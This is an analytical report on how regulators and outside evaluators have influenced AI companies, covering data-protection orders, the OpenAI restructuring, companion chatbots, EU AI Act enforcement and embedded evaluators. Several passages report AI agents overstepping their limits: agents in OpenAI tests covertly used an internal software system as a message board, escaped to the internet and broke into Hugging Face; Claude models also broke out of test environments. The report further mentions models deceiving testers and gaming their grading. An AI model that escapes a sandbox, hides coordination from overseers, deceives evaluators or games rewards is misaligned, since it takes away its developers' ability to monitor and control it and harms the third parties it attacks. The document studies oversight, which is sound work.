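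In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. All of them said that leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Companies that want to pause but would lose too much by pausing alone would be expected to set such conditions. A company that never intended to pause could also set them, because they may never be met. None of the proposals defines what would trigger a pause or end it.

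Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it first promised to pause, and in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones. Since then, keeping the promise has become more likely to require a sacrifice. In 2023 the important thresholds were well beyond what any model could do. In May 2025 Anthropic had to activate stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had reached one of them. Developers can become less restrained as they stand to gain more from abandoning restraint, and here the potential gain grew with each new model, even if neither rivals nor regulators changed.

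The companies' explanation is partly that they learned from experience, and it has some merit. Wang and colleagues found several White House commitments so vague that it was unclear what would fulfill them, and Anthropic did have difficulty testing for its thresholds. It also makes little sense for a company to promise a level of security it can't reach without a government's help.

If a company were changing its commitments only to correct mistakes, some of the changes would go against its own interests. Reviewers have repeatedly asked for measurable thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that most frameworks still lacked them. Over the same period, all four of the leading American developers loosened their commitments to pause. Anthropic's risk reports and outside reviews are a partial exception because they take time and expose the company to criticism, though they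 are a much smaller burden than a pause would be.

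## What have investigations of AI companies changed?

OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy on 31 March 2023, a day after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The order was based on a law that was not written for chatbots but was binding and carried penalties, unlike the promises AI companies made to the White House that July.

Most investigations of AI companies have likewise relied on older laws, such as those on privacy, mergers, charities or online safety.

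### Orders under data protection law

The Italian authority, the Garante, acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a regulator immediately halt the use of personal data. It objected that OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and didn't check users' ages. On 11 April it listed what OpenAI would have to do by the end of the month to get the order lifted.

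ChatGPT returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, an age question and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. These changes matched items on the Garante's list, so the order very probably caused them. OpenAI had also just given users worldwide a setting to keep their chats out of training, but it could plausibly have done so to attract business customers. It announced a business subscription at the same time, and employers were worried about staff pasting company secrets into the chatbot.

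In its final decision, announced in December 2024, the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It fined OpenAI and ordered it to run a public information campaign, but never made it retrain the model. OpenAI challenged the decision in court.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating similar problems in 2023. In July the press published the FTC's 20-page demand for information from OpenAI, which asked about false statements concerning real people, a leak of user data, and how the company trained and tested its models. No public charges followed, and OpenAI did not publicly attribute any changes to the demand. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so this one may have had effects that outsiders can't see.

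Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In May 2024 Meta told European users that from 26 June it would train AI models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The campaign group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries on 6 June. Eight days later, after the Irish regulator asked it to wait, Meta paused the plan and said it was disappointed by the request.

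Meta cited the regulator's request as its reason for pausing, which companies rarely do, and it stopped only 12 days before the training was due to start. The complaints may have mattered too, since they could have led other regulators to issue emergency orders against Meta. The pause lasted about eleven months. Meta began training on the posts on 27 May 2025, after the regulator's intervention had led it to add clearer notices, an easier objection form and measures to filter out personal details.

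X, the social network, trained its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts from 7 May to 1 August 2024. That August the Irish regulator asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order, the first time it had used that power. X agreed on 8 August to stop using those posts, and made the undertaking permanent on 4 September. Users had also complained loudly in late July when they found that X had turned the training on by default, but X gave its undertaking in court, so the case is the likelier cause. The undertaking covered only about twelve weeks of posts. In April 2025 the regulator opened a new inquiry into how X used Europeans' posts to train Grok.

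The Garante's power to halt data use had less effect on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, than on OpenAI. When the Garante questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but its website reportedly still worked in Italy. OpenAI had complied within a day, probably because it wanted to keep doing business in Europe.

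### A board seat and a restructuring

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, obtained a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board after the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. On 8 December the UK's competition authority asked for views on whether the partnership amounted to a merger. The European Commission and the FTC began asking questions in January 2024. Microsoft gave up the seat on 9 July, seven months after the first inquiry.

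Microsoft said it no longer needed an observer on OpenAI's board because the new board had made enough progress. That is plausible, since the seat was a response to the crisis. The timing is also weak evidence against antitrust pressure as the cause, because the Commission had said in late June that it couldn't review the investment as a merger. But some pressure remained, since the Commission still planned to question the partnership's exclusive terms and the British and American inquiries were open.

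Microsoft gave up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board but kept its investment and commercial rights. If it did so because of antitrust pressure, the move fits the theory of regulatory threat, which predicts that companies will make visible concessions that give up little. In March 2025, the UK competition authority decided that the partnership was not a merger it could investigate.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained much more from OpenAI. The company began as a nonprofit, and in December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit board's control of the business. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorney general of each state can sue to stop a charity from misusing its assets. Both were already reviewing the plan.

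On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and cited its discussions with both attorneys general. The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October with conditions. The nonprofit appoints the directors of the business and can remove them, and those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can require changes to a model or halt its release.

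Of the cases brought under older laws, this one came closest to the decisions that matter for dangerous models. But OpenAI had already said in September 2024 that its safety committee could delay a release, so on that point the attorneys general turned an existing practice into a promise they could hold the company to. OpenAI also faced pressure from Elon Musk, a co-founder who was suing to stop the restructuring, and from former employees and charities campaigning against it. Investors had made some of their money conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2025, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to settle with the two officials who could delay it.

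### Companion chatbots and children

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots as companions. The agency used its power to study an industry, which lets it compel answers but not stop a product.

Seven weeks later Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, and gave questions from regulators as one reason. This was a costly change for a service popular with teenagers, and at first sight an impressive result for an inquiry that couldn't order anything.

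The order of events makes the FTC's part look smaller:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's death |
| 26 August 2025 | The parents of a 16-year-old who died sue OpenAI |
| 29 August 2025 | Meta says it will limit what its chatbots discuss with teenagers |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI says it will add parental controls within a month |
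| 11 September 2025 | The FTC sends its orders |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots |
| 28 October 2025 | Two US senators propose banning AI companions for minors |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces its ban |

OpenAI and Meta had announced new protections before the FTC acted. A US senator had already opened an inquiry into Meta, and 44 attorneys general had warned the industry in August. Character.AI's decision came after the FTC's orders, but also after a year of lawsuits and one day after the senators proposed their ban. The FTC's inquiry may have hastened the decision. The lawsuits better explain the change as a whole, because they came first and could cost the companies a great deal even if no regulator acted.

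### Grok's sexualized images

At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the model from Musk's company xAI, to undress people, including children, in photographs. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X urgently on 5 January 2026. On 9 January X began letting only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's account on the platform. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which lets it ask a court to block a service.

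On 14 January, the day California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. These main restrictions came nine days after Ofcom's first contact and two days after its formal investigation began. They can't be attributed to the British inquiry alone, because public outrage was also at its height and US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January.

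The change was also incomplete. In mid-January, Reuters reporters asked the Grok chatbot to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person pictured hadn't consented. It produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests, and for 29 of 43 two weeks later. By then Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such pictures. X had restricted Grok most where outsiders could easily see the results. Similarly, American cities had slightly cleaner air on days when pollution monitors were running.

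### The first test of the EU AI Act

These investigations concerned user data, company structure or released products. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened while developers were testing models, and they led to the first inquiries under a law written for frontier AI.

OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes how the company lost control of the agents. During training in May, agents that were supposed to work separately found that they could leave files for each other in an internal system for installing software. They used the system as a message board and found a way through it to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a resulting outage in early July didn't understand how serious the problem was. They rebuilt the system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

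In the test that led to the break-in, agents had to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents looking for the answers online broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform, between 10 and 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. It had been running the tests without the safeguards and monitoring it used elsewhere. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

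After OpenAI disclosed a failure of its own, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company. They had broken into three organizations, as Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic appears to have found these incidents because of OpenAI's disclosure, without waiting for a regulator to ask.

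The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been "very cooperative" until the office's enforcement powers began that month. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office asked developers how they protected their models from theft by people or by AI, and how much access they gave outside evaluators. Some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

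OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been among the companies already talking to the Commission. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin reported in mid-October, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A formal request matters because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply, whereas the company can choose what to leave out of a voluntary one. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations based in the EU. According to Stanciuc, it was still assessing the replies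 in early December and could open formal cases that month or in January.

### Does the Act cover internal research?

Whether the Commission can win such a case depends partly on two exemptions in Article 2 of the AI Act. One covers models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

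OpenAI has a straightforward argument for both. The model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI was testing internally and never meant to release. Law firms had been giving similar advice before the dispute. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* says that models a company uses only internally are generally outside the Act, as long as they aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect individuals' rights.

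The Commission could also use those two conditions to apply the law to an internal model. The agents stole credentials and obtained some private data from Hugging Face, so they may well have affected individuals' rights. An internal model could also be essential to a product if the company uses it to build the next model it sells. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies can't assume a model falls outside the law just because they never release it. She considers the question especially important for AI systems that help create their successors.

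The Commission can also rely on Article 55, which extends the duty to assess and reduce risks to those that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. If the research exemption covered everything that happens before release, the word "development" would have little effect. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Defenders of the exemption can answer that Article 55 applies only to models the Act already covers, and that a research model never becomes one.

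The Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, so the words "real-world conditions" help the Commission less than they appear to. The agents attacked real servers, but OpenAI had planned to keep them inside the laboratory. A court could still find it odd that a company is better protected when its agents escape a test by accident than when it carefully arranges a trial in public.

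Whether the exemption for testing before release applies may depend as much on which models were tested as on its wording. OpenAI says that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, repeating one of the exploits and copying private data into a public dataset, and it doesn't describe that model as internal-only. The exemption can't easily cover a model already on sale, so the Commission's case would be stronger if it concerned tests of released models.

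Lawyers had anticipated this problem. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, set out four ways the Act could cover internal use and tested them against both exemptions. Pistillo treated the scientific research exemption as particularly complex.

Both sides also have practical arguments. Developers that face penalties for whatever happens during dangerous tests may run fewer of them and learn less about what their models can do. But developers often remove safeguards for such tests, as OpenAI did, so exempting the tests would leave some of the riskiest work unsupervised. Reporting raises the same problem. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents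 may not be.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed, and when

The changes that OpenAI has described came before the formal request it received in October:

| Date in 2026 | What the companies did | What the EU did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, then discloses the break-in | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents | |
| 2 August | | Enforcement powers begin |
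| 7 August | OpenAI says it has begun isolating and monitoring tests of Astra, its next model | |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training, and new rules for stopping tests | |
| 24 August | | First formal requests, mainly to other developers |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its large paused training run | |
| 11 September | | Commission mentions its power to recall models |
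| October | | Formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If the monitor raises a severe alert, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the new security adds about 20% to the computing needed for some training, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was also rewriting its safety framework.

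The October requests can't have caused any of this, but the AI Act might have, because OpenAI had long known that the Commission's powers would begin on 2 August. Companies can respond to an investigation before it starts. American utilities, for example, cut their emissions a year before the government sued any of them. An expected investigation could also have affected how much OpenAI chose to publish.

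The break-in itself is a better explanation. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day it detected the intruders in its own systems, and any company whose agents had taken over an internal research cluster would want to fix the problem. OpenAI attributes the new safeguards to the incident and to Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and mentions no regulator. Astra had already triggered a rule in the company's own framework. Both companies were also preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and investors dislike a company that loses control of its product.

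OpenAI's explanations haven't been entirely consistent. On 18 August it told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening them "in response to this incident" and, separately, because of Astra. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for its safety framework in July, which makes it harder to believe that the company had planned to tighten its safeguards all along.

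The pause was short. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI held back some large training runs for longer than two weeks but restarted the main one on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. The company had paused in order to make those improvements, so the restart doesn't mean its restraint had faded. Whether it keeps up the monitoring will be a better test, because monitoring uses computing power every day and the company would save money by weakening it once attention moves on.

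Less is known about Anthropic's changes. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), mentions a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organizational changes. The entry dates from 1 September, so these changes also came before the October requests. But an AI system wrote the entry, and the halt doesn't fit well with Anthropic's mid-August statement that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

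A better candidate for an effect of the AI Act is the EU's access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing that model and OpenAI's Astra. It had waited three months for Mythos 5, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), and got it less than six weeks after the Commission gained the power to demand access. The new power may have ended the delay, but the two sides had been talking for months, and the break-ins gave Anthropic its own reason to want outside help.

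### Where scrutiny worked

| Case | Power behind the scrutiny | Change and timing | Did it last? | Best rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy and OpenAI, 2023 | Halt data use | Offline in a day; new controls in four weeks | Service resumed with the controls | Business customers wanted the worldwide training setting |
| FTC and OpenAI, 2023 | Demand information | None visible | – | Effects may be confidential |
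| Ireland and Meta, 2024 | Halt data use | Training on posts paused before it began | Eleven months | Complaints by noyb |
| Ireland and X, 2024 | Seek a court order | Stopped using some posts within days | Permanent, for those posts only | Users' anger |
| Microsoft's board seat, 2024 | Review mergers | Seat given up after seven months | Partnership continued without it | The crisis had passed |
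| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–25 | Sue to protect charitable assets | Nonprofit kept control after about five months | Became a condition of the deal | Musk's lawsuit; public campaigns |
| Italy and DeepSeek, 2025 | Halt data use | App left Italian stores; company rejected EU law | Unclear | It left the stores before the order |
| FTC and companion chatbots, 2025 | Demand information | Character.AI announced its ban in seven weeks | Ban due in force that November | Lawsuits over deaths |
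| Grok's images, 2026 | Block a service; impose fines | Main limits in nine days | Only partly effective two weeks later | Public outrage |
| EU and the break-ins, 2026 | Demand access; restrict or recall models | No known change after the October requests | – | Earlier changes followed the break-ins |

The clearest and fastest effects mostly came where a regulator could stop something the company wanted to do soon. OpenAI wanted Italian users back, Meta had set a date to start training, and OpenAI needed its restructuring to go through. The two FTC inquiries could only demand information, and they have had fewer visible effects. In 2023 both the Garante and the FTC questioned OpenAI about false statements and a data leak, but only the Garante could shut off the service, and only its action produced changes that outsiders can trace.

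That comparison has weaknesses. The FTC acted after the Garante, when OpenAI had already fixed some of the problems. The Garante also told OpenAI exactly what to change, which makes it easier for a company to comply and for outsiders to notice. And DeepSeek shows that the power to stop a product achieves little if the company has little to lose in the regulator's country. These ten cases are also among the best known, so investigations probably work less often than they suggest.

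Scrutiny had only a narrow effect on training. The Irish regulator affected which European posts Meta and X could train on, and when, but neither company had to withdraw or retrain an existing model, and both could keep training on other data. None of the investigations under older laws visibly made a developer test a model more carefully before release, though OpenAI's safety committee could halt a release to require more careful testing.

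Internal testing changed most at OpenAI in August 2026, when the company was responding to a serious accident and had received no formal request about it. The AI Act offers a way to make such changes last. Before ordering a company to act, the Commission can open a formal dialogue, accept commitments from the company and make them binding. If OpenAI offered its 30-minute rule and the Commission made it binding, the company would need the Commission's agreement to drop it. But a company that believes the research exemption covers its testing has less reason to offer commitments.

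## Can evaluators without legal powers restrain an AI developer?

The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. Most people who test unreleased frontier models have no such power. The developer decides whether to give them access and what to do about their findings.

### What government testers can see and demand

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can rely only on their agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, which then had a different name, access to major new models before and after release.

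How much access testers get depends on the developer and the test. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release. Testers of hacking ability often get a model with some safeguards removed, because they learn little about a model's ability if it refuses to attack anything.

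The two government bodies can publish their results, and in late 2024 they released joint reports on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. But such reports omit the companies' confidential information, and neither body can order a company to act on the findings.

Companies have still acted on some findings. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, and that it had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said that attacks by the British and American testers had led it to restructure some of its safeguards. Both companies wanted to know about weaknesses that criminals could exploit, so the testers didn't need to threaten them. Companies are harder to persuade when acting on a finding would delay a profitable model.

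### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught failures like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it. The risk also depends partly on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders can't judge by testing only the model.

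In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. That month or soon after, companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic moved first, announcing employee-like access for a team from METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it can't veto the assessments, a limit that *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported.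 Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
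| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests of model behavior are | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

These arrangements are narrower than what Altman promised. The nonprofit research lab Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It will see some of OpenAI's tests and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access.

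Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a large gap because an internal research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in. An unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over OpenAI will read what the public version omits.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The evaluators accepted redactions in return for one important concession: Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. A refusal can therefore hurt OpenAI's reputation if readers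 assume that it had something to hide. But readers can't tell whether a company withheld a valuable training method or an embarrassing failure.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He concluded that the program doesn't meet Altman's pledge, though OpenAI may use it as a bridge to something better. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access, but the two sides haven't settled the details.

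### Had AI doubled the speed of Anthropic's research?

METR's dispute with Anthropic is the best test so far of what an evaluator with deep access can achieve. The two disagreed about how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If each model helps build the next one faster, companies and governments have less time to prepare safeguards.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes it in two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from, say, faster growth in computing power.

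In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's reasoning on this subject, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably.

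In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

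The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

On 5 November METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so the estimate didn't prove that Anthropic had crossed the line. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed it.

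In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but objected that those models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions, reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list in general terms the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

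Outsiders therefore have to take a good deal of the assessment on trust. METR says that much of the withheld evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a second expert opinion would be useful. But Anthropic's reason for withholding it is hard to dismiss, because a safety assessment that detailed how a company doubled its rate of progress could help competitors do the same.

Two weeks earlier, METR had reviewed a different part of the August report under terms that looked much worse. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method. But that review relied entirely on the company's own internal report. Evaluators who see more confidential material will also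 have to omit more from what they publish, so deeper access doesn't automatically give the public more evidence.

### Did METR make Anthropic change its position?

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May | METR faults the February risk report |
| August | Anthropic reports a speedup below a factor of 2 |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its estimate of about 2 |
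| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold |

The November statements to investors appeared in the S-1, the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public. In the first filing, which seems to predate METR's report, Anthropic was already close to saying what it said in the second. The report therefore may not have forced the second statement, even though that statement came five days later.

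That doesn't rule out METR's influence. Its staff had been working on the assessment for months, and Anthropic had to read a draft to redact it. The company may have written the first filing knowing roughly what METR would say.

Securities law could have mattered more than METR's reputation. A company can be liable for misleading statements in an S-1, and an estimate of "about two" from someone who had seen the private data would have given the company's lawyers a good reason to update the filing. METR would have had influence because investors could have used its findings in court. METR would have less influence over a company with no plans to sell shares.

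Anthropic may also have changed its position because its models had kept improving. In its amended filing, it said that it had met the threshold and that it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without conceding that its August report had been wrong.

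Drafts of the filings aren't public, so they can't be checked for changes in wording after METR shared its findings. While preparing to sell shares, Anthropic let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion, but that doesn't show that Anthropic trained or released any model differently as a result.

### Has outside testing delayed or changed a release?

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against using it, even internally, because it deceived people too readily in tests. Anthropic published this advice in its report on the model. It kept training the model and released a later version that May, saying it had largely dealt with the problem. Apollo's warning may have influenced the extra training. But the version Apollo tested was unfinished, and Anthropic's own staff had found related problems, so the company might have done the same training without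 the warning.

A British test contributed to a larger change in 2026. On 4 August the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models that month, briefly paused its own tests, and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The training pause is probably the one that the OECD's incident database recorded. Before restarting, Anthropic built software that detects and blocks attempts by a model to escape a test.

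Five days before the institute's report, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own, so it might have paused anyway. It didn't report delaying a release. As part of its new precautions, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep those models off the internet by default and monitor them in real time. The request was reasonable because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, but it also shows that a developer can set conditions for a government body that tests its models.

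Governments have changed releases when they went beyond testing agreements. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a US government order (Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*). The government feared that people could get around the models' safeguards, a risk Anthropic called minimal. By 1 July, the company was restoring Fable 5 with additional safeguards, including one that passes suspicious requests to another model (Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger*).

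Eleven days after news of the order, Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners before the public. The Trump administration had requested this, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). OpenAI was not under an order, but it had just seen the same government take a competitor's models offline. This looks like general deterrence, which a nonprofit evaluator making the same request could not have relied on.

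The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has also delayed releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at a trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice and that its questions had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's nonprofit control, found this encouraging but noted how little is known about when and why the committee acted. The committee can halt a release, so evaluators who report to it may have more influence than those who report only to the public. Transluce's agreement lets it take concerns directly to the committee.

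Some of the best-documented delays at Anthropic involved no outsiders. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model had learned to game its grading. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Companies might therefore make some of the changes credited to outside evaluators even without them.

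### Can employees speak to evaluators?

An evaluator who works in the developer's office can ask staff what went wrong recently. This may be more useful than running another test, but it works only if employees feel safe answering.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

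Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share more than that permission covers, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't tell whether the punishment fitted the conduct without seeing the investigation's evidence. But colleagues who don't know exactly what they are allowed to share have a reason to tell evaluators less. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

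The law gives employees more protection when they talk to officials than when they talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns recognizes employees' right to report to government agencies, such as the SEC and California's attorney general. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. METR and Apollo are neither government agencies nor part of the company.

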